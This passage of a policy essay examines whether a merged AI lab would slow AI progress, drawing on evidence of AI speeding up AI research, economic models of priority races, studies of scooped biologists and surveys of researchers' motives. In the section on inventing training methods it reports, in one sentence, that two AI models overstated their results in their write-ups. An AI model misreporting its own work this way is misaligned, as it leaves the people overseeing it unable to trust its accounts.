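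The very high pay of a few researchers reflects what they are worth to one company against its rivals, which can be a lot even if they speed up the field only a little. If someone finds a better training method three months before anyone else would have, the field gains three months at most, but the employer gains a three-month lead that could be worth a fortune. Companies may also be paying for what a recruit knows about a former employer. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. When Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, AI as a whole may have advanced no faster, because one lab lost the researcher that the other gained. Still, the high pay does suggest that these researchers are hard to replace. Axios notes that research depends on trust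 and on teams that work together for long periods, so departures can interrupt projects.

A few people may matter more for the work they direct than for the work they do themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software on their own. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $6 million. With such a budget, an ambitious researcher can try far more ideas than an equally ambitious one could a few years ago. Computing power therefore competes with ambition as an explanation for the pace of AI development, but it also increases the effect of ambition.

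Companies' decisions also come from people. Someone at OpenAI, for example, chose to pursue the Navier–Stokes problem. If the heads of a few companies want to be first, AI may advance quickly whether or not their staff do. The ambition of perhaps a dozen people would then be what mattered, and a merger would replace most of them with one director who answered to governments.

The fact that researchers can be replaced is therefore a weaker objection to a joint lab than it first appears. It applies more strongly to a plan like Forethought's, which would pay for much larger training runs. If computing power determines how fast AI advances, such a lab would speed it up even if its scientists were in no hurry, unless its managers chose to pause.

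### How much of the research AI does

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that computing power alone does not explain the pace of AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, for which METR spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models.

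Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

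Google came to a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that people remained involved even though AI was automating some components. Decrypt reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people took part, not how much of the work they did. An engineer might plan a whole program or correct one line, so the saving in human labour could be large or small.

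A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term can cover anything from AI that helps scientists find bugs to AI that designs its successors alone, so his claim may not contradict the October report. He gave no measurement that would settle whether it does.

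A better model can speed up the person using it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. On that task, someone with the older model would have had to work nearly twice as long to keep up, which most ambitious people can't do for long.

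But AI research consists of many tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has listed more than sixty of these tasks. Coding is among the most automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs coded entirely through AI. He concluded in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that AI had automated a major component of AI research.

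Choosing good experiments takes more judgment, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do it. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Work stopped after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a chip widely used for AI) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. They scored models on efficiency, so matching the expert's result with half the computing power counted as twice as good.

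Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so the models were learning to reach a given result more efficiently much faster than they were learning to get better results. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the study doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

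Researchers at Anthropic tested research judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the test's choice of the better proposal about 77 per cent of the time, and Fable 5 did so about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Models are improving quickly, but people had better judgment on this test, even though they often disagreed with one another.

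Inventing a new method seems to be harder still. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of invention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers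 that are easy to check.

OpenAI divides the work between people and AI in much the same way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. By November, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

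AI has therefore taken over much of the coding and some of the choice of experiments, but less of the choice of problems and the invention of methods, for which scientists get most of their credit. This could make human motives more important for a while. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 deciding what to try and 80 coding and running experiments. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and people's decisions still take 20 of them. Making those decisions faster would then shorten the project by a much larger proportion than before.

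Human motives would lose most of their influence only if AI took over those decisions too. Companies have good reason to attempt this, and a professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected them to "try to remove the humans, by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

### Credit when a model finds the result

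Automation also changes what a researcher can gain by being first. Mathematicians know whom to credit when one of them proves a theorem. If a company's model proves it instead, they could credit the people who built the model, the people who chose the problem, or the earlier researchers whose work the proof depends on, but it is easier to credit the company.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and others, 2026), names the company in its title, where a paper about a human proof might name a mathematician.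 The committee said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

If this becomes common, it will weaken Oldenburg's exchange of credit for disclosure, and scientists outside the labs will have less reason to publish. A scientist who expects a company's model to finish the work and the company to take the credit might keep a promising idea private, as Boyle's contemporaries did. The Yang–Mills committee offers some reassurance, because it noticed the missing credit and said so publicly. But five experts cannot examine every result AI produces, and they would see little of a secret joint lab's work.

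Researchers inside the labs could lose public credit as well, which might make them less eager to compete with one another. But their employers would have more reason to compete, because a famous result, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, is publicity for the model that found it. Automation may therefore turn a race to be first between scientists into one between companies, which a merger is much better suited to ending. Some personal rivalry would remain over who built the model and who thought to apply it to the right problem.

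### A last chance to contribute

Automation could also make researchers more ambitious while they still have something to contribute, but the evidence mostly suggests that they want to be paid before their skills lose value. Axios reports that some already see a "narrowing window" for those skills. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even very successful engineers often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Someone who wants money can change employers without working any faster.

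The effect on people who want credit probably depends on why they want it. Much of the value of credit comes later, through better jobs and more freedom to choose one's work, so a scientist who expects a short career has less reason to build a reputation. Those who want to be remembered have more reason to hurry, though some may decide not to rush to make a discovery that AI would make next year anyway.

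The effect of scientists' ambition on a joint lab would depend on when the lab opened. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the lab opened before anyone had built one, it would employ people who wanted to be remembered at the time they had most reason to hurry. If it opened later, it would depend less on its scientists' ambition and more on what its managers told the AI systems to do.

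## How the reward for being first changes the speed and quality of research

A merger of AI companies would end the competition between them, but their researchers could still compete for credit. Whether they kept hurrying would depend on how much each could gain by finishing first. In economists' simple models of races in other fields, a merger can leave the incentive to hurry unchanged or remove most of it, depending on how the lab divides the credit. Studies of biologists who raced to determine the structures of the same proteins give some idea of how strong the incentive is in practice and how it affects their work.

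### Why economists see priority as a form of pay

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in 1994 that science rewards first results instead of effort because effort is hard to judge. A scientist who has found nothing in three years may have been lazy or unlucky. It is much easier to check whether a result is correct and whether anyone had published it before. Paula Stephan took a similar view in a 1996 survey of the economics of science. The reward is credit, which scientists later turn into jobs, grants and prizes. They can earn credit only by publishing, which is Oldenburg's exchange of credit for disclosure.

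Rewarding the first team to publish is harsh on whoever comes second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) summarises Dasgupta and David's explanation that a team publishing second cannot prove it would have finished without the first team's paper. Other scientists might want to share the credit more evenly, but they would risk rewarding people who had only copied.

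A joint lab would have less of this problem. Its managers could read the experiment logs, see that two teams were both a week from the answer, and reward both. They could also see much of the effort that outsiders cannot, and could order researchers to share results with colleagues. They would therefore have less need to reward whoever is first than a scattered profession has. They might do so anyway, because rewarding the winner takes less time and judgment than reading the logs.

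### How priority spreads scientists across approaches

Priority also affects which methods scientists try. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990, and Michael Strevens in 2003, that it keeps them from all choosing the most promising one. Suppose a hundred people are working on a method with a 60 per cent chance of success. A newcomer who joins them, with the same chance as anyone else of being first, can expect about 0.6 per cent of the prize. Someone working alone on a neglected method with a 5 per cent chance can expect up to 5 per cent of it. A scientist who wants credit therefore has a reason to try the neglected method, and doing so also improves the chance that somebody solves the problem. Strevens concluded that priority divides the work efficiently, even by a central planner's standards.

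A joint lab would have an actual planner, who could assign a few people to each neglected method. But the planner would need to know each method's odds of success, and might be attached to one method. The director of a single AI lab in the 1980s, for example, might well have stopped funding Hinton's work on neural networks. A merger could therefore slow AI progress by narrowing the range of ideas people try, even if everyone in the lab worked as hard as before. It could narrow safety research in the same way.

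Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that Strevens treats the scientific community as handing out prestige in a single act. Scientists hear about discoveries at different times and usually credit the first person they hear of. Thomas Schelling, for example, is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, but Schelling went on to write a popular book. Rubin and Schneider describe a similar case in physics. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact at the time, and John Bell got the credit when he found the same flaw in 1964.

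Rubin and Schneider built a model in which news of a discovery spreads through a social network. In the model, prestige could accumulate among people who were already well placed in the network, even when nobody was biased and everyone was equally skilled. They argue that rewarding priority can then also move scientists away from the best division of labour. For example, scientists who expect others to get the credit may have little reason to take up a neglected method, even if they would be the first to make it work.

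Hill and Stein found a similar advantage in real races between biologists. Well-known labs that scooped little-known ones received 65 per cent of the citations to the two papers, while little-known labs that scooped well-known ones received only 46 per cent, less than the labs they had beaten.

In a secret joint lab, news of results would spread mainly through team leaders and directors. Researchers with good access to them might get credit for something a colleague had done first, so ambitious people would have reason to compete for access as well as for results.

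### A race between four researchers

Economists developed the standard models of research races around 1980, mostly to study patents. In a simple version, each researcher i has a constant chance of success per year, hᵢ, and these rates add up to H. The first to succeed wins a prize worth V. Everyone prefers a prize today to one next year, and the discount rate r measures how strongly.

For researcher i to win at time t, nobody can have succeeded before then, which has probability e^(−Ht). Researcher i must also succeed at that moment, which happens at rate hᵢ. The prize is then worth Ve^(−rt) in today's terms. Adding up these possibilities over all future times gives an expected payoff of

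V·hᵢ/(H + r).

Four researchers who each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year together succeed at a rate of 0.4, so the first finishes after two and a half years on average. With r = 0.05, each can expect 0.1/0.45 of the prize, or about 22 per cent. Their reason to hurry is the gain from working a little harder. If one of them raises their rate while the others keep theirs the same, their payoff rises by V(H + r − hᵢ)/(H + r)² per unit of extra rate, which is about 1.73V. Going from 0.10 to 0.11 is therefore worth roughly 1.7 per cent of the prize.

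Most of this gain comes from the other three researchers, who each lose about 0.49V on the same scale, or 1.48V together, because someone else has become more likely to win. The remaining 0.25V comes from making the discovery sooner. A single decision-maker who held the whole prize would gain just that 0.25V, because it wouldn't matter which of the four finished first. If the four split the prize equally whoever succeeded, each would get a quarter of the 0.25V from their own extra effort, or about 0.06V.

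| How the lab or the profession awards the prize | Return to extra effort |
|---|---|
| Four researchers compete for all of it | 1.73V |
| Two teams of two compete for all of it | 1.23V for the team |
| One decision-maker holds all of it | 0.25V |
| Four researchers split it equally, whoever succeeds | 0.06V each |

In the formula, each researcher's return depends on how many rivals compete for the credit, not on how many employers they have. If the four researchers worked for four companies and the companies merged, each researcher's return would still be 1.73V as long as the merged lab gave all the credit to whoever finished first. Even two competing teams would have nearly three-quarters of the original incentive. If the lab divided the same total effort among nine competing teams, each team's return would be about 2.00V, which is higher than before the merger.

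The same formula applies to companies that compete for a market, where it supports the case for a joint lab. If four equal companies merge, the return on the commercial prize falls from 1.73V to 0.25V. A merger would therefore slow AI considerably if competition between companies sets the pace, but much less if researchers' desire for credit does. Both probably contribute, and a researcher who owns shares in their company has a stake in both prizes.

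A rival outside the merger would weaken even the commercial effect. Suppose a foreign competitor succeeds at a rate of 0.4 a year, as fast as the four companies combined. Each company's return is then 1.04V before the merger, and the merged lab's return is 0.62V afterwards. The merger removes about 40 per cent of the incentive, compared with 86 per cent without the outsider. The arithmetic would be the same if the outsider were an AI system expected to make the discovery by itself soon.

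Equal shares of credit reduce the incentive most, but they encourage free-riding. In a team of four, researchers who work late do all the extra work themselves but receive only a quarter of the benefit, so they will often choose to go home. In a lab of a thousand, they would receive a thousandth. That might suit people who want capabilities research to slow down, but equal shares would weaken the reward for finding a dangerous flaw in a model just as much. A lab could share credit equally for capabilities work and give individual prizes for safety work, although researchers would then have a reason to present as much of their work as possible as safety.

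All these figures are returns to effort, and they don't measure how much harder anyone would work. Someone who already works seventy hours a week cannot do much more, however large the prize. The model also assumes that past work does not bring success any closer and that nobody sees a rival pull ahead. Researchers in a joint lab would probably know how their colleagues were doing. Those far behind might give up, while those who were level might push harder.

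### How long to wait before publishing

Researchers in a race also have to decide when their work is good enough to release. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) analyses how long researchers who make a breakthrough in private should develop it before announcing it. Waiting improves the work but gives a rival time to publish.

A much simpler version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that r = 0.1 and that a project reaches a share 1 − e^(−t) of its potential quality after t years, so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. A researcher without rivals does best to wait 2.4 years, which maximises e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) and brings the work to 91 per cent of its potential.

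Suppose that a rival may publish at any moment, at a rate of 1 a year, and that the second to publish gets nothing. The risk of being scooped has the same effect as extra impatience, so 1.1 replaces 0.1 in the formula. The researcher now publishes after 0.65 years, at 48 per cent of potential. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' full model, the rival makes the same calculation, so how soon each researcher publishes depends on how soon the other does.

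An AI developer would spend some of the waiting time testing a model and correcting its faults. A joint lab would remove the pressure to cut testing short if it had no outside rivals and gave each project to one team. The pressure would remain if two of its teams were preparing competing models and the directors planned to release only the first one ready.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that the effect on quality depends on whether researchers get better at discovering ideas or at developing them. In the simple version of their model, if AI doubles both the rate at which rivals finish and the speed at which a project improves, a researcher publishes after four months instead of eight, with almost the same quality. If only the rivals get faster, quality falls from 48 to 32 per cent. Automation would therefore harm quality most if it sped up the production of new models much more than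 the testing of them.

### What scooped biologists lose

All these examples rest on the assumption that the winner takes everything. To find out how much the loser gets, Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams often pursue the same protein without knowing of each other, and there is usually one right answer. When they finish, they deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore identify pairs of teams that had both finished before either could see the other's structure. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

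In one case, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, raced to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

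Across all the races, scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. They were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published at all. Most of the citation gap came from differences in where the papers were published, because scooped papers received only 4 per cent fewer citations than winning papers in the same journal. Editors' preference for novelty therefore accounts for a large part of the penalty, and some journals now promise to consider recently scooped papers.

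The races were not a perfect experiment, because teams from North America and the top fifty universities won somewhat more often and might have received more citations anyway. But the winners' and losers' structures were almost equal in quality, and Hill and Stein adjusted their estimates for the teams' experience, location and record. Their main comparison also leaves out teams that had not finished when a rival's structure came out. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit their own, and often used the time to add more structures or analysis.

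Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6 per cent less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work had received 20 per cent fewer citations. The citation loss was 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans, so novices have the most reason to worry about losing a race.

Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein overestimated both the chance of being scooped and the harm it would do. Asked to imagine that they had just submitted a paper, the 822 respondents put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 per cent on average, while the archive suggests about 3 per cent. They expected to lose 59 per cent of their citations if it happened. Together, these estimates imply an expected loss of 16 per cent of a paper's citations, about 25 times the actual figure. Only 9 per cent of the scientists invited took part, and those who worry about being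 scooped may have been more likely to respond. Even so, Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) quotes Hill as saying that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

Such a mistake can make people hurry more than their real incentives justify. In the example of when to publish, suppose that researchers who lose the race can still publish but get less credit. If researchers expect losing to reduce their credit by 21 per cent, their best choice is to wait about 2.2 years and reach 89 per cent of potential, almost as if they had no rival. If they expect a 59 per cent reduction, they wait about 1.3 years and reach 72 per cent. A joint lab could therefore reduce the hurry by treating runners-up well, but only if its researchers believed that it would, which might take years for scientists from universities where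 everyone fears being scooped.

### What racing does to the work

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined whether the rush to be first makes the science worse. They used 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured each structure's importance by its predicted citations, based on facts known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They judged quality by standard technical measures, including how finely the data resolved the structure and how well the proposed model fitted data held back to test it. The archive calculates or checks these measures, so authors cannot exaggerate them.

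Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were over 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner, but those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The same pattern appeared among projects run by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot fully explain it.

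Important proteins might also have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve, but allowing for their size and complexity changed the results little. Hill and Stein then looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia whose job was to fill gaps in the archive. According to Kellogg Insight, these groups worked through lists of proteins without pressure to write many papers. They published about 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the poor quality, the consortia should have had just as much trouble with important proteins.

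The two groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the consortia did better work on important ones. After subtracting the decline in the consortia's own work, Hill and Stein attributed to competition a fall in quality of 0.4 standard deviations and a saving of more than four months. These figures probably understate the effect of competition, because the consortia may also have cared a little about being first.

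Of the examples here, the consortia are the closest to a joint lab whose staff do not depend on being first. They support the idea that such a lab would be more careful, but not that it would be slower. On average, they deposited their structures about a year sooner after collecting the data, probably in part because they usually did not stop to write a paper. A joint lab might similarly develop AI faster by using the time that researchers now spend on publication. The comparison is limited, though, because scientists who joined the consortia may have cared less about credit in the first place, while a merger would bring in researchers who had chosen to compete.

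Hill and Stein avoided that problem in a survey experiment by deciding at random which scientists would imagine a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish a project. Those told that a competitor was very unlikely said 17 months, and those told that one was very likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Answers followed a similar pattern in most of the other fields they surveyed, from ecology to optics. But the scientists were describing what they would do, and may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

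Other biologists eventually repaired most of the poor structures, but they usually had to grow new protein crystals and start almost from the beginning. On average, three years passed before anyone improved a structure. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were attempts to correct rushed work, and scientists would have repeated some of the experiments anyway.

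Hill and Stein expect the same effect in other fields if people agree on which problems matter, lose something by coming second, and improve their work by spending more time on it. AI research often meets the first condition, because companies compete on the same benchmarks. It probably meets the second, although the loss is far from total because several companies can sell similar models. The third depends on the type of work. Careful testing usually takes time, but a researcher looking for a new training method may have the right idea on the first day or never. Competition is therefore more likely to harm the testing of a model than the idea behind it.

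Structural biologists once limited races without merging their labs. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to solve the structure. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein suggest that a similar rule could work where most of the uncertainty comes early, because competition would still help start a project but would not rush its completion. A joint lab could enforce such a rule more easily than a scattered profession. Its managers could give the rest of a project to the first team to show that a method worked, and move the other teams elsewhere. Teams would still race to be first to show this, and might claim success too early.

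### The race for the insulin gene

Scientists in a hurry may break safety rules as well as produce poor data. In early 1977, a team led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard to clone the rat insulin gene. Success would bring scientific fame and could lead to a way of making human insulin in bacteria, which drug companies badly wanted.

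Under the rules that followed the Asilomar conference, researchers could use only certain plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had to certify each plasmid for this kind of experiment. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the same university had made a new plasmid, pBR322, that worked particularly well. An NIH advisory committee had approved it, but the San Francisco team used it to clone the gene before the agency had certified it.

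The scientists later said that they had confused approval with certification. When they realised their mistake, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an older plasmid that the NIH had certified. They announced their success in May 1977, and their paper did not mention the first attempt. The public learned of the breach in September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. A Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter about it in November.

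The breach probably endangered nobody, since the NIH certified pBR322 in July. No one can know whether the team would have checked the rules more carefully without a rival, but it had a strong reason not to look too closely, because waiting until July would have given Harvard several more months to finish first. Merging the teams' employers would not obviously have helped. The teams raced because only one could be first, even though their universities were not selling competing products and the NIH funded research at both and set the rules for both.

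## What AI researchers say they want

AI researchers rarely say they want to be first, but hardly anyone has asked them. People at frontier labs who talk about their reasons mention the good AI could do, the belief that someone else would build it anyway, and money. The large surveys have mostly covered academics, and their questions were about risks or jobs rather than credit. It is therefore unclear whether being first is a leading motive among the people who build frontier AI, though some of the answers give clues.

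### Conversations with people in the labs

The journalist Jasmine Sun has come closest to asking lab researchers directly what they want. For a personal project, she spoke off the record with friends, acquaintances and strangers at frontier labs, for an hour each, about their broad views on AI. She described the conversations in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Most of the researchers could not say how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future, because they expected AI to take so many jobs, and she then asked why they were building it.

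The most common answer was that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases and make goods so cheap that people can live comfortably without working. Many also thought that somebody was bound to build very powerful AI with or without them, so by taking part they could at least make it safer, and they might as well own a share of the proceeds. Sun also met many young workers who had sought jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" once AI made their labour worthless. She thinks the phrase is partly a joke, but takes it seriously because it affects where people choose to work.

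Nobody in her account said they wanted credit. That answer was unlikely, though, because she asked people how they justified building something they thought might do great harm, and wanting to be the one who discovers it is not much of a justification. A researcher can sincerely hope to cure cancer and still be upset when another team does it first.

It is also hard to know how typical Sun's acquaintances are. She says in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that she interviewed more than 50 people for a related essay in The New York Times, but some of them were economists and policymakers.

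Field and colleagues were more systematic. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Only seven worked at a frontier company, though four more had previously. Nine were academics. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviewers began by asking what had brought each person to their work and what motivated them, but the published paper, which is about the automation of AI research, does not tally the answers.

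Participants who discussed competition talked mostly about companies. In 12 of the interviews, they suggested that a lab with a model able to speed up AI research would keep it from the public to avoid helping competitors. In explaining why labs had to release products and show investors that revenue was growing, a startup founder said that they "need to and want to win against each other".

Participants also mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities, which they expected to help advances spread beyond the lab that made them. This is the study's closest evidence of a wish for credit, since people boast to be admired. However, companies also boast to raise money, and some of the more sceptical participants said labs had good reason to exaggerate for investors.

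The interviews are more informative about whose admiration lab researchers might want. Participants at frontier companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some lab participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. A researcher who has made that move may care little about the opinion of university scientists but a great deal about the opinion of colleagues who share the belief. Such a researcher could be intensely competitive without caring much whether the work appeared in a journal.

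In an August 2026 report on researchers who change employers, Axios said that status and ambition can matter as much as money in a field where many people think their work could determine which company develops transformative AI first. But this was the reporter's judgment, and the remark about ego came from a recruiter, not from the researchers. Merton would have expected researchers not to admit to such motives, since he thought scientists were ashamed of wanting recognition. The recruiter may also have misunderstood them.

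### The belief that someone else will build it anyway

Many researchers outside Sun's circle also think very powerful AI is inevitable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 4,260 authors of AI papers surveyed in June and July 2024, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings.

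Company leaders apply similar reasoning to their rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among these leaders that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who had grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

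The belief that AI development will continue without them is often a sound reason for researchers to stay in their jobs. If a worried researcher leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI carry on, and Anthropic hires a replacement. The researcher gives up a salary and some influence, and perhaps delays development by a few days.

The belief that AI is coming anyway does little to justify hurrying. Someone who held it could take a job at a lab and work on safety, or just work normal hours. To justify working late on capabilities, they also have to believe that it matters who builds AI first, for example because they trust their own company more than its competitors. That belief gives them a moral reason to want to win, but an interviewer would find it very hard to tell this reason apart from a wish for credit, and the researcher might not be able to either.

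The claim that others would do the work anyway is also in some tension with the claim that one can make it go better from inside. If any competent replacement would make the same choices, joining a lab does little harm but also little good. People can hold both views if they think they don't affect whether AI arrives but do affect how safe it is. This may be true of some jobs, but it is also convenient to believe, because it lets people take credit for making AI safer without accepting any blame for making it arrive sooner.

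O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Many who hold this belief are therefore probably enthusiasts rather than reluctant participants. The survey can't show whether the belief or the desire came first, since wanting something to happen can make it seem bound to happen. Some believers were also worried, with 5 per cent naming existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest concern, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought such AI was not inevitable.

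Researchers who race reluctantly would probably slow down in a joint lab backed by a working ban. Others could say that a colleague would run the experiment if they refused, or that a country outside the agreement might. They could also use the most common answer Sun heard, that AI will cure diseases, as an excuse. If it will, more people die with every month of delay, which is a reason to hurry even if there were only one lab.

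### What the surveys asked

Surveys of what AI researchers want from a job tend to leave out credit. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people who had recently completed AI doctorates at leading American universities. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 people, or 11 per cent of those invited, replied and rated nine features of a job. The top four were room to grow, good colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64 and 70 per cent called each of these extremely important, and about half said the same of salary.

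The nine options did not include recognition or being first. A scientist who wanted to be known for a discovery and one who was only curious would both probably have chosen growth or research interests. Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom, but by 2026 top researchers were telling Axios that they cared deeply about computing power. Preferences from 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people want now.

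The omission persists in newer work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), computer science students in Canada and the United States ranked pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture, ethical concerns and professional development. Some of the 129 respondents added other considerations, including the company's reputation and how much the job would help their careers. Students looking for work are not frontier researchers, but their additions suggest that people will mention something close to status if a survey lets them add their own answers.

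Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when humanity should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Of those who answered, 23 per cent said "as fast as possible", 28 per cent said soon but not that fast, 42 per cent said eventually but not soon, and 7 per cent said never. Among respondents from industry, 36 per cent wanted it as fast as possible, but there were only 18 of them. The question didn't measure personal ambition, since a researcher who wants the whole field to take another twenty years can still want to be the one who succeeds.

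Researchers' views on credit may show most clearly in their answers about what to publish. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in September and October 2019, and 524 of the 3,030 they contacted replied. 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Support was also strong for sharing results and detailed methods, and weaker for code and training data.

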